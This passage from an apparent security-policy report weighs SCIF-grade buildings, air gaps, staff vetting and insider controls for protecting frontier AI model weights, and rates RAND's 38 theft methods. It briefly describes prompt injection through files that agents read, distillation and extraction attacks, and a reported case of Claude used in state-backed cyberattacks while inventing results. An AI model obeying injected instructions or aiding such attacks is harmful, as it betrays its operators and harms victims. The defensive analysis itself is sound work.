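The figures are illustrative, and a researcher who runs several experiments at once would lose less. A company could also keep screened copies of popular libraries and recent papers inside the network, so researchers wouldn't have to wait for most requests.

### What is known about people who work this way

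Even supporters of SCIFs for AI don't know how much working in one would reduce productivity. In a footnote, Volkov and colleagues wondered whether SCIFs would change auditors' productivity by 20 percent, a factor of two or a factor of ten.

Intelligence agencies have used SCIFs for decades, but little of that experience has been recorded as data. INSA, an association of intelligence agencies and contractors, noted in *Reimagining the SCIF Life* (2023) that many studies had examined remote work and work-life balance, but none had covered the cleared intelligence workforce.

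Most of the evidence on how SCIFs affect work is argument rather than measurement, though the arguments are plausible and come from people who know the work. In The Cipher Brief's *The US Intelligence Community's Complicated Relationship with Telework*, a former analyst who spent most of his career of more than 35 years in windowless vaults argues that modern technology makes this unnecessary. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, argues in *The Future of the IC Workplace* (2021) that moving work out of SCIFs reduces building costs, raises productivity and helps agencies compete for talent.

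When the pandemic forced agencies to try remote work, the change also raised concerns about teamwork, workplace relationships and wellbeing, according to INSF's *The Future of the IC Workforce* (2021). Leaving the SCIF therefore has drawbacks too. *Moving to the Unclassified* (Weinbaum, Chan and colleagues, 2018) had already recommended that agencies moving work to unclassified sites give managers ways to judge the performance of staff they can't see. Without such measures, an agency can't tell whether the move helped.

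This experience only partly applies to AI research. Analysts who move to an unclassified office also stop working with classified material, so their tasks change along with their surroundings. Intelligence officers also chose a career that requires working in secure rooms, while an AI researcher who dislikes such rooms can often join a competitor that has none. The rules may therefore hurt recruitment and retention more at an AI company than at an intelligence agency, especially if no other AI company adopts them.

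Design can make SCIFs more pleasant to work in. In *Creating SCIFs That Secure and Inspire*, SCIF designers Bonham and Brown argue from experience that surroundings affect productivity, morale and retention, though they give no figures. They suggest courtyards inside the perimeter and natural light where security allows it. The SL5 Standard's ban on windows would rule out much of that light.

### What wartime secrecy did to invention

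The best data on secrecy and research come from the Second World War, when the US patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret. It lifted the orders all at once when the war ended. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) uses this episode to study how firms reacted.

Firms that received many secrecy orders moved their patenting away from the affected fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960. Some temporarily stopped patenting altogether. Gross's *The manifold impacts of compulsory invention secrecy* finds that the effect was strongest among firms outside the wartime research effort. Later patents were also less likely to cite inventions that had stayed secret for a long time.

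ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), based on an earlier version of the study, reports that secret patents filed in 1945 received 15 percent more citations than those filed in 1940, which generally stayed secret for longer. Citations are only a rough measure of how much later inventors built on an idea.

The wartime patent secrecy policy also seems to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, according to Gross, who is quoted in the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *WWII Policy Kept Patents Secret, Slowed Innovation*.

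The 13 percent figure is a poor forecast for an AI company. Secrecy orders stopped inventors from publishing or selling their work, whereas a SCIF mainly restricts how colleagues share work that the company may already keep secret. The orders also didn't restrict phones or internet access, as a SCIF does. The shift between fields is more relevant, because researchers who can choose their projects may likewise avoid those that require a SCIF. The company could then have its least willing or least experienced people working on its most sensitive models.

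### Five levels of vetting

Government clearances are not available to a company that only wants to protect its own weights. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* replaces them with five private "sensitivity levels", SenL-1 to SenL-5:

| Level | What it adds for the employee |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A background questionnaire, a standard confidentiality agreement, periodic criminal checks and account audits |
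| SenL-3 | Reports of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and references, and notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | Special rules for people who look after weights, intensive monitoring of their work on protected systems, and restrictions after they leave |

Everyone fills in the questionnaire, even at the lowest level. The Standard calls it a "Private SF-86", after the form people complete when applying for a government clearance. The company repeats its checks every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. With 200 people at SenL-5, it would have to recheck about 15 a month.

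The levels fit poorly with the building rules. Every terminal on the protected network has to be in a Red Zone, which only people at SenL-5 may enter without an escort. If 20 people in an office of 200 held SenL-5, each would have to escort nine colleagues all day. The company could instead vet all 200 to the top level, but then the lower levels would serve little purpose inside the office. A later version of the Standard could fix this by letting people at SenL-3 or SenL-4 work unescorted in rooms that contain only terminals.

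The two-person rule also needs a practical reading, because "at all times" would literally mean staffing an office overnight. Each round-the-clock post takes about five employees, by the estimate used earlier for guards, so two posts would take about ten people with top-level vetting. Forbidding anyone to be in the office alone would cost far less, and the alarms could protect the office when it is empty.

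### Foreign researchers

A citizens-only rule would deny access to many researchers at AI companies. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article in the online law and policy journal Just Security, cites an estimate that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. In a team of 200 with the same mix, that would be 140 people. Fewer than 140 would lose access, because the figure includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied abroad.

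The Tech Spec offers little help with foreign staff, because its chapter on them covers only officers from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. These officers may enter a SCIF without an escort or extra measures if everything in it is releasable to them. Otherwise the SCIF needs measures such as separate areas, coloured tape on the floor, privacy screens and "no discussion" signs. An AI company could use the same methods to separate projects, but they would be tiresome in an office where many people had different permissions.

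A company that certifies its own building can decide whom to admit, within the limits of export law. The law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The scope of these controls can change quickly. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

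Just Security recommends basing vetting decisions on a person's contacts and conduct wherever export law allows it, and matching the checks to what each employee can access. Most employees would only have their immigration status checked and their names screened against government lists. Those who test unreleased models for weapons knowledge would also be asked about their travel, finances and continuing ties to certain countries. The few who can move weights or disable a model's safeguards would undergo the most thorough checks.

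This approach would let most foreign researchers keep working, but Chinese citizens may need individual licences. Export rules contain exceptions for citizens of some partner countries, with no comparable exception for Chinese citizens, who make up a large part of the field. Of the researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences, 38 percent earned their first degree in China.

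### Privacy laws

State law limits how far a company can investigate its staff. Many AI companies have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) applies when an employer uses an outside firm's investigative report. The employer has to tell the employee what the inquiry covers, get written permission and let the employee request a copy of the report.

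Disclosure protects employees from secret and mistaken accusations, but it can also warn a spy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that companies shouldn't have to share a counterintelligence assessment with a job candidate. The SL5 Standard also lists as an open question how California's privacy law and Illinois's biometric data law apply to monitoring. The Illinois law is relevant even to a fingerprint reader at the door.

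The government could help with vetting, which a June 2026 national security memorandum lists among the kinds of assistance that agencies may offer AI companies. Just Security suggests that agencies could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation about access. It also suggests that Congress could override the state procedures for a narrow set of roles. Either change would make it harder for a wrongly suspected employee to learn the reasons for the suspicion and respond to them, so the company would need some form of independent appeal.

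### How to reduce the burden

The SL5 Standard applies its strictest computing rules to the Weight Enclaves, where it allows only signed code and bans interactive coding. Elsewhere on the protected network, people can try out code quickly without a full human review.

This arrangement is hardest on researchers who study a model's inner workings, including many who work on safety. They need direct access to the weights, and they often work by running a few lines of code, looking at the result and adjusting the next few. A company could give them approved measuring tools with settings they can change from outside the enclave. The researchers could also develop new methods on small or openly available models, then submit only the finished code for signing.

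Everyone else could use terminals in protected offices, which the Standard allows far from the data centre, for example in San Francisco, so researchers wouldn't have to move to a remote site. The terminals can be as simple as the locked-down laptops that Volkov and colleagues proposed, with software that monitors for unusual activity and can lock a terminal remotely. The office still has to be a Red Zone, so researchers would avoid relocation and travel but would still be searched and vetted.

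The biggest saving could come from leaving ordinary research outside. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes "differential security", under which stricter rules cover only internal models that pose more risk than the company's best public one. Suppose the strict rules halve a researcher's output, and protected models take up 30 percent of the company's research:

70% + (30% × ½) = 85%

The company would lose 15 percent of its output instead of 50 percent. The comparison with the public model is weak because customers can use a public model without having its weights, so those weights are still worth stealing. A company should therefore relax the rules for experiments on small or open models before it relaxes them for the weights of its main product. It also has to keep people who work on both protected and ordinary projects from bringing protected methods into the ordinary ones.

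### Do AI agents make it easier?

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, now write much of the code at leading developers. A SCIF's ban on phones doesn't affect agents, they can keep working after staff go home, and a researcher at a terminal can direct many of them at once. A capable model inside the air gap can also answer some questions that would otherwise require the internet. Under the SL5 Standard, agents would run experiments in confined machines outside the Weight Enclaves.

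The difficulty is that they produce more work for people to check. Suppose a company's agents write 100,000 lines of code a day, and a careful reviewer can check 200 lines an hour:

100,000 lines ÷ 200 lines per hour = 500 hours of review a day

The daily review would occupy more than 60 people. If only 2 percent of the code had to run inside an enclave, the review would fall to ten hours. Agents therefore make it more important to keep the enclaves small.

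Incoming data is harder to manage. An agent may read thousands of files in a day, and any of them could contain instructions meant to take control of it. If agents request 10,000 outside files a day, the scanner flags 1 percent, and each review takes 15 minutes, people will spend 25 hours a day on reviews. Attacks that the scanner misses still get in, and the Standard says that today's detectors are not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

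If a company has a strong model of its own, agents would probably make its researchers' work easier but give its security team more to do. A company that relies on another firm's coding model would be worse off, because it couldn't reach that model from inside the air gap unless that firm agreed to install a copy there.

### Would companies water the rules down?

Sceptics doubt that companies would maintain this much isolation in a race. Managers who hear that only a sealed network will stop a state attacker may install something weaker and still call it SL5. Even if the rules start out sound, a series of reasonable exceptions could weaken them. If a company raised an enclave's outbound limit tenfold to rescue a late project, stealing the one-terabyte model from the earlier example would take about five weeks instead of a year.

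Proponents accept part of this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* expects that, without a change of course, SL5 will probably arrive only after AI can automate AI research. It also says reaching SL5 while staying productive would take unprecedented coordination between companies and governments.

Isolation may cost AI companies less as their models do more of the research. The SL5 Standard predicts that a company whose models do much of its research will get more value from internal work than from customers. A sealed network would then cost the company less in lost sales. But when research moves faster, each lost week also means more lost progress, so the pressure for exceptions could grow.

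The other answer is to find the problems early. Security staff from several AI companies contributed to the Standard, though this doesn't commit their employers to it. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, reports that Thiergart's team is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier laboratories.

A mock site could supply the missing evidence on productivity. The same researchers could do similar tasks inside and outside it, in random order, while the team recorded how long each task took and which exceptions they requested. If they kept requesting the same exception, the designers could look for a safe way to meet the need before a company had to decide on it under competitive pressure.

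## How much would it stop attackers who come through networks, suppliers or insiders?

A SCIF-grade building does little by itself to stop attackers who come through networks, suppliers or insiders. Cutting the network connection helps against many more kinds of attack, but people with authorised access remain a serious danger. The building matters most after a company has closed the easier routes, because anyone who can reach an isolated network's cables can reconnect it.

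### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine groups. It included a method if it found evidence of real use, or if enough of its experts vouched for it.

The table below judges each method against two versions of the same data hall. In the first, the hall follows ICD 705 but its servers keep their ordinary internet connection. In the second, every system that holds the weights or can reach them is also behind an air gap, and no outside customer uses the model. The ratings are inferences from the rules, not RAND's own scores:

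- "Closed" means that a hall that follows the rules should defeat the usual form of the attack.
- "Narrowed" means that the attack becomes harder, or that only some forms of it still work.
- "Untouched" means that the attack works about as well as before.

A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about or hasn't yet fixed.

| Group | Method | ICD 705 alone | ICD 705 plus an air gap |
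|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Known flaw, fix not installed | Untouched | Narrowed |
| | Known flaw, no complete fix | Untouched | Narrowed |
| | Single zero-day | Untouched | Narrowed |
| | Large supply of zero-days | Untouched | Narrowed |
| Stolen logins | Tricking staff | Untouched | Narrowed |
| | Guessing or cracking passwords | Untouched | Closed |
| | Passwords or keys left exposed | Untouched | Closed |
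| | Using one stolen login to gain more access | Untouched | Narrowed |
| Breaking the access system | Weak encryption or login checks | Untouched | Narrowed |
| | Deliberate back door | Untouched | Narrowed |
| | Flaw in the access software | Untouched | Narrowed |
| | Stolen master key or certificate | Untouched | Narrowed |
| Going around the defences | Wrong settings | Untouched | Narrowed |
| | Less protected copies | Untouched | Narrowed |
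| | Less protected ways to log in | Untouched | Closed |
| AI-specific attacks | Flaws in machine-learning software or hardware | Untouched | Narrowed |
| | Tampering with machine-learning supplies | Untouched | Narrowed |
| | Prompts that make the system run code | Untouched | Narrowed |
| | Working out weights from answers | Untouched | Closed |
| | Training an imitation on answers | Untouched | Closed |
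| Unusual access to data | Crossing an air gap | Untouched | Narrowed |
| | Stray signals and other side channels | Narrowed | Narrowed |
| | Eavesdropping and wiretaps | Narrowed | Narrowed |
| Physical access | Walking in or breaking in | Closed | Closed |
| | Infected devices left for staff to find | Narrowed | Narrowed |
| | Work devices at home or in hotels | Narrowed | Closed |
| | Hacking locks, cameras or alarms | Closed | Closed |
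| | Opening tamper-resistant hardware | Narrowed | Narrowed |
| | Armed break-in | Narrowed | Narrowed |
| | Military takeover | Untouched | Untouched |
| Supply chain | Services and equipment | Narrowed | Narrowed |
| | Outside code | Untouched | Narrowed |
| | Suppliers with access to data | Untouched | Narrowed |
| People | Bribery or persuasion | Untouched | Narrowed |
| | Extortion | Untouched | Narrowed |
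| | Planted job candidates | Untouched | Narrowed |
| | Pressure from investors or partners | Untouched | Untouched |
| | Access approved by company leaders | Untouched | Untouched |

The totals are:

| | Closed | Narrowed | Untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICD 705 alone | 2 | 7 | 29 |
| ICD 705 plus an air gap | 8 | 27 | 3 |

The building therefore helps against nine methods, and the air gap gives some protection against another 26. These totals don't measure risk, because they depend on how RAND divided its list. For example, RAND counts four ways of exploiting software flaws separately but puts talking past a receptionist and cutting through a wall in the same entry.

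### The doubtful cases

Several ratings could reasonably be different. "Walking in or breaking in" is rated closed because RAND's examples are mostly people who pose as cleaners or bring in a device during maintenance, and a SCIF's escorts and entry checks address both. A fast break-in is harder to stop because, given the earlier timings, guards may arrive too late unless sensors detect the intruder outside the hall.

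The ban on portable drives reduces the risk from infected devices but doesn't eliminate it, because it depends on people obeying it. According to RAND, the malicious software that infected the US Defense Department in 2008 came from a USB device found in a car park on a base in the Middle East.

ICD 705 only slightly narrows the risk from suppliers' equipment. It calls for approved telephones and a record of outside connections to building systems, but it doesn't require anyone to inspect the servers. The record is still useful because attackers can enter through a building contractor. The attackers who exposed the financial information of 110 million customers of the retailer Target entered through the company's heating and cooling contractor.

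ICD 705 alone doesn't stop employees who have been bribed, extorted or planted by an attacker, because they can send the weights out over the internet. Searching bags at the exit achieves little while that connection is open. An accredited SCIF would also require government clearances, but that requirement comes from other rules, and a company that certifies its own building can't issue clearances.

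Giving ICD 705 no credit for checking equipment would lower the count from nine methods to eight. A more generous count could add five methods to the nine, for a total of 14, which is still well under half the list. Three of the five use employees, one uses suppliers, whose technicians need an escort, and one uses passwords on sticky notes, which outsiders can no longer see.

### What can still cross an air gap

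Most ratings in the last column are "narrowed" rather than "closed" because an air gap makes software flaws harder to reach but does not remove them. Staff still have to bring in updates, data and new hardware, and any of these can carry malicious code.

Attackers have crossed air gaps many times. RAND cites a report in which the security company ESET identified 17 families of malware that reached isolated networks over 15 years. ESET suspected that states were behind all of them. Many operated for years before anyone found them.

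Isolated networks also connect to the internet by accident. Many classified networks run automatic tests for this, and one of RAND's experts said such networks had about 300 unintended communications a year. That is one person's figure, but it describes organisations that take isolation seriously. RAND recommends a similar test for AI companies from SL4 upwards, in which harmless software inside the protected system keeps trying to contact the internet so that the security team can find any gaps.

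A company that never tests its air gap, or leaves a copy of the weights outside it, could therefore be much less protected than the table shows.

### People who already had access

Four leaks from secure US government facilities show how much damage someone with authorised access can do.

Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, worked in a SCIF on a base in Iraq under the rules that preceded ICD 705. In a statement to her court-martial in 2013, she described copying military reports onto a rewritable disc and taking it back to her quarters. She gave hundreds of thousands of documents to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked material. Model weights would have been much harder to steal this way. A disc of that kind holds about 700 megabytes, so for the one-terabyte model used as an example earlier:

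1,000,000 megabytes ÷ 700 megabytes = about 1,430 discs

A modern portable drive removes that obstacle, so the ban on drives is more important for weights than it was for documents.

Edward Snowden, a contractor at a National Security Agency site in Hawaii, took an estimated 1.5 million documents, according to a 2016 review by the House intelligence committee. The Defense Department's inspector general examined the agency's reforms in 2016, three years after the loss. It found that the agency still didn't consistently lock its server racks and hadn't effectively reduced the number of people with special access to its systems. An AI company therefore shouldn't assume that writing such rules is enough.

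Jack Teixeira, who maintained computer systems for an Air National Guard intelligence unit in Massachusetts, shared classified documents on the chat service Discord and was sentenced to 15 years in prison in 2024. The Air Force inspector general's report described night-shift staff working alone for hours, with no controls on what they printed. Some of his colleagues knew of his suspicious behaviour but didn't fully report it. A data hall also has a small night shift, which is a good reason to follow the two-person rule there.

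The case most like a theft of weights is the loss of the CIA's hacking tools, which WikiLeaks began publishing as Vault 7 in March 2017. Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, had copied them in 2016 from a development network kept apart from the internet. A jury convicted him in 2022. The agency's internal review estimated that he took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, and the upper figure is 34 times the size of the example model.

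The review blamed shared administrator passwords, a lack of effective controls on removable media, and poor monitoring of what users did. The CIA learned of the theft about a year later, from the publication. A buyer who wanted to use stolen weights secretly would have no reason to publish them, so an AI company with the same weaknesses might never find out.

These four cases are known failures, and nobody can count the thefts that secure facilities prevented. The cases do show that a guarded building and even an isolated network can fail when one trusted person can copy data without a second person noticing.

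### Controls on insiders

RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant danger. A spy agency can recruit even an employee who wouldn't knowingly betray the company to a foreign state. Its recruiter can pose as a journalist, business partner or campaigner and appeal to a cause the employee already supports. For example, someone who thinks AI research should be more open might believe that leaking a model serves the public.

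A company can limit what an insider can do. At SL3, RAND would let at most 20 people copy the weights, at most 50 access them directly on an isolated network, and at most 100 run their own code but get only limited output. Everyone else would use software that answers requests without revealing the weights. Some experts thought the weights could not be secure unless the total fell to a few dozen people or fewer, while others considered that unnecessary or impractical.

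Colleagues can also help detect insiders. RAND cites a Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking information. In almost 40 percent of cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. A company could learn about some thefts early if staff knew whom to tell and trusted that person to act fairly. It can start on this without building a secure facility, while its models are still in an ordinary data centre.

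### Reported thefts in 2025 and 2026

No AI developer appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights in 2025 or 2026, but this is weak evidence that none took place. RAND notes that the most capable attackers usually stay inside a network for years before anyone discovers them, and companies have commercial reasons to keep a theft quiet.

In the clearest court case from this period, which concerned AI hardware and software rather than weights, a California jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. According to prosecutors, he uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account, and a colleague scanned his badge at the office entrance while he was in China. A SCIF with a guard who recognised employees might have exposed the false badge record, but the files went out over the network, and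 ICD 705 alone would not have closed that route.

Other public accusations are about imitating models. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used answers from OpenAI's models to train its own. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Both claims come from developers that compete with the companies they accuse. If they are right, securing a building could not have stopped the attackers from collecting the models' answers.

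### Why a model that serves customers is harder to protect

In distillation, an attacker sends a model many questions, collects the answers and trains another model to respond in the same way. The new model has different weights and may be worse than the original. But the attacker needs less research and data than the original required, and never has to enter the data centre where the original is kept.

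In a related attack, model extraction, the attacker tries to work out the original weights from the model's answers. RAND cites researchers who recovered one layer of several OpenAI models through ordinary customer access. Its experts' opinions on extracting a whole model ranged from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". Full extraction is slow because there are so many weights, and the attacker has to send a very large number of questions without anyone noticing.

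In the table, distillation and extraction are marked as closed behind an air gap only because the hall is assumed to have no outside customers. To sell access to the same model, the company would have to let requests into the hall and answers out. Even with a very restricted connection, both attacks would return to "untouched", changing the totals to 6 closed, 27 narrowed and 5 untouched. With an ordinary internet connection, the table's first column would apply to the hall again.

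Companies have some defences. RAND recommends limiting how fast each account can use the model, looking for patterns across accounts and slightly altering some outputs. It also warns that these methods are new and less reliable than most of its other measures. The limit on each account is easy to get around. At 100 tokens a second, one account could collect:

100 tokens × 86,400 seconds = 8.64 million tokens a day

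With 1,000 accounts, an attacker could collect 8.64 billion. The company therefore has to recognise that the accounts belong to the same attacker, which is difficult if they use different names, payment methods and locations.

The SL5 design limits the outbound connection, which protects the weights better than it protects the model's behaviour, because a useful collection of answers can be much smaller than the weights. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* therefore lists a model's outputs among the assets that need protection.

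A company could keep its strongest model behind the air gap and sell a weaker one, so that anyone who imitated the public model would get only the weaker model's abilities. This works while the strongest model is more useful for internal research than for sale, but the company gives up the revenue from selling it. RAND's inference data centre, described earlier, wouldn't replace that revenue, because its design doesn't suit a mass-market service.

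### Why the building still matters

The best argument for a physical baseline is that someone who can touch the equipment can undo many other protections. An intruder could connect an isolated server to a hidden transmitter, replace a part with an altered one, or install a device that records passwords. Encryption doesn't always help, because a planted device can still be in place when an authorised person unlocks the data.

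These attacks don't need a spy agency's budget. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable with a hidden chip that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Ordinary criminals also break into data centres. At one facility in Chicago, attackers overpowered a guard and stole servers in the fourth break-in there in two years.

Shared data centres make physical attacks easier. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) reports that colocation, in which several companies rent racks in the same building, makes up more than 90 percent of the world's public data centres and about a fifth of global computing capacity. An American company could train a model inches from equipment that belongs to a Chinese company, and China's intelligence laws may oblige that Chinese company to help the state.

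A neighbouring tenant has a legitimate reason to be in the building, and so do the contractors who constantly replace servers, often local people on short contracts. Shah and Feldman argue that a tenant or technician with regular access could get around keycards, cameras and entry logs, then plant a listening device or swap a component. Renting a rack could be cheaper and less risky for an attacker than a complicated hack.

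Their article is an opinion piece and doesn't identify a case of anyone stealing weights this way. The mechanism is plausible, though, and it weakens the ratings in the table's air-gap column, most of which depend on nobody being able to reach the cables. In a shared hall, an attacker might be able to add a connection in a few minutes.

ICD 705's perimeter and entry controls directly address the problem of sharing a room with rivals, but a company doesn't need a whole SCIF to solve it. It could first move its weights to a locked room or a building of its own, which RAND already recommends at SL4, and decide later how strong the walls should be.

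That move is currently voluntary. Shah and Feldman report that a US rule from January 2025 restricted where companies could store weights and required them to keep the weights on separate servers, but that the rule is effectively no longer in force. They want regulators to set basic standards for building access, staff screening and hardware checks. All three would help in an ordinary data centre too. The standards would be harder to enforce abroad, where most new data centres are being built and US regulators have little authority.

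### Why remote attacks may need the money first

Remote attacks are usually cheaper and safer for the attacker. A thief in a data hall can be arrested, while a hacker in another country probably won't be. RAND cites a service that helps criminals steal logins, even where staff use a second check such as a code on their phone, for $400 a month. Individual zero-days sell for between $10,000 and $2.5 million. At the highest price, the $10 million budget of an OC4 operation would buy:

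$10 million ÷ $2.5 million = 4 zero-days

A leading intelligence service may pay much less for each attack, because it finds flaws itself and can use the same one against several targets. RAND also reports that China requires people who discover software flaws to tell the government before they tell the affected company. A state could therefore have many flaws to use at once, and a company that had planned for one or two might lose several layers of defence at the same time.

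AI is reducing the skilled labour these attacks require. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from roughly one time in ten in early 2024. Such tests are usually easier than attacking a defended company network, so the results don't show how often real thefts would succeed. Newer models are likely to score higher.

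In November 2025, Anthropic said that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in cyberattacks on about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Claude sometimes invented results, so people still had to check them. AI may also help plan a break-in, but for now a person still has to get past the guards.

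Digital defences are also quicker to install. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls against organised criminals and insiders, adapted from a government catalogue that many organisations already use. The controls cover 31 attack methods that these attackers could readily use, and RAND designed them for a company to introduce step by step within six to 12 months. A new SCIF-grade hall would take about 30 months by the earlier estimate, so a company that started both today could have SL3 at least a year and a half before the hall opened.

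RAND's 2024 version of SL3 includes the guards and searches described earlier, as well as testers who try to get into the building. A company that adopts SL3 first would therefore still have some physical security.

The main objection to going no further than SL3 is that it isn't designed to stop leading state services. RAND judged eight of its 38 attack methods to be realistic only for OC4 and OC5 attackers, so a company could fully meet SL3 and have no defence against those eight. The six-to-12-month figure is a design goal rather than a record of what companies have achieved.

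### An example of what to pay for first

A simple calculation shows how the best use of money changes over time. Suppose that, in one year, a company's weights have a 20 percent chance of theft through the network, a 5 percent chance of theft by an insider, and a 1 percent chance of theft through a break-in. All these figures are assumptions, and the calculation treats the three risks as independent. The total chance of theft is:

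1 − (0.80 × 0.95 × 0.99) = about 24.8%

A perfect SCIF that removed the break-in risk and changed nothing else would lower the total only to 24 percent. Halving the network risk instead would lower it to about 15.4 percent.

Now suppose the company has strong digital defences and an air gap. The network risk is down to 1 percent and the insider risk to 2 percent. Attackers who can no longer get in remotely turn to the building, so the risk of a break-in rises to 5 percent:

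1 − (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95) = about 7.8%

Removing the break-in risk would now reduce the total to about 3 percent. The same building would prevent more than half of the remaining risk, although it made almost no difference before.

Nobody knows the real probabilities, and they would differ between companies. A company that rents racks in a shared building abroad may face a much higher physical risk than this example assumes. A company that already has its own guarded site and an air gap may gain more from better insider controls than from stronger walls.

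A company still below SL3 should first track down stray copies of its weights, then cut the number of people who can copy them, and then adopt the rest of the SL3 controls. It should move out of shared halls during the same period. SCIF-grade construction becomes a better use of money when the company is ready to isolate the systems that hold its weights, because the walls then protect a network that attackers can no longer easily reach from outside.

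A company that expects to need an isolated hall in 2029 still has to choose the site and layout early, but those decisions cost little compared with the whole building and needn't take money from SL3. If the security team is too small to do both, SL3 should come first because it protects the models the company already has.
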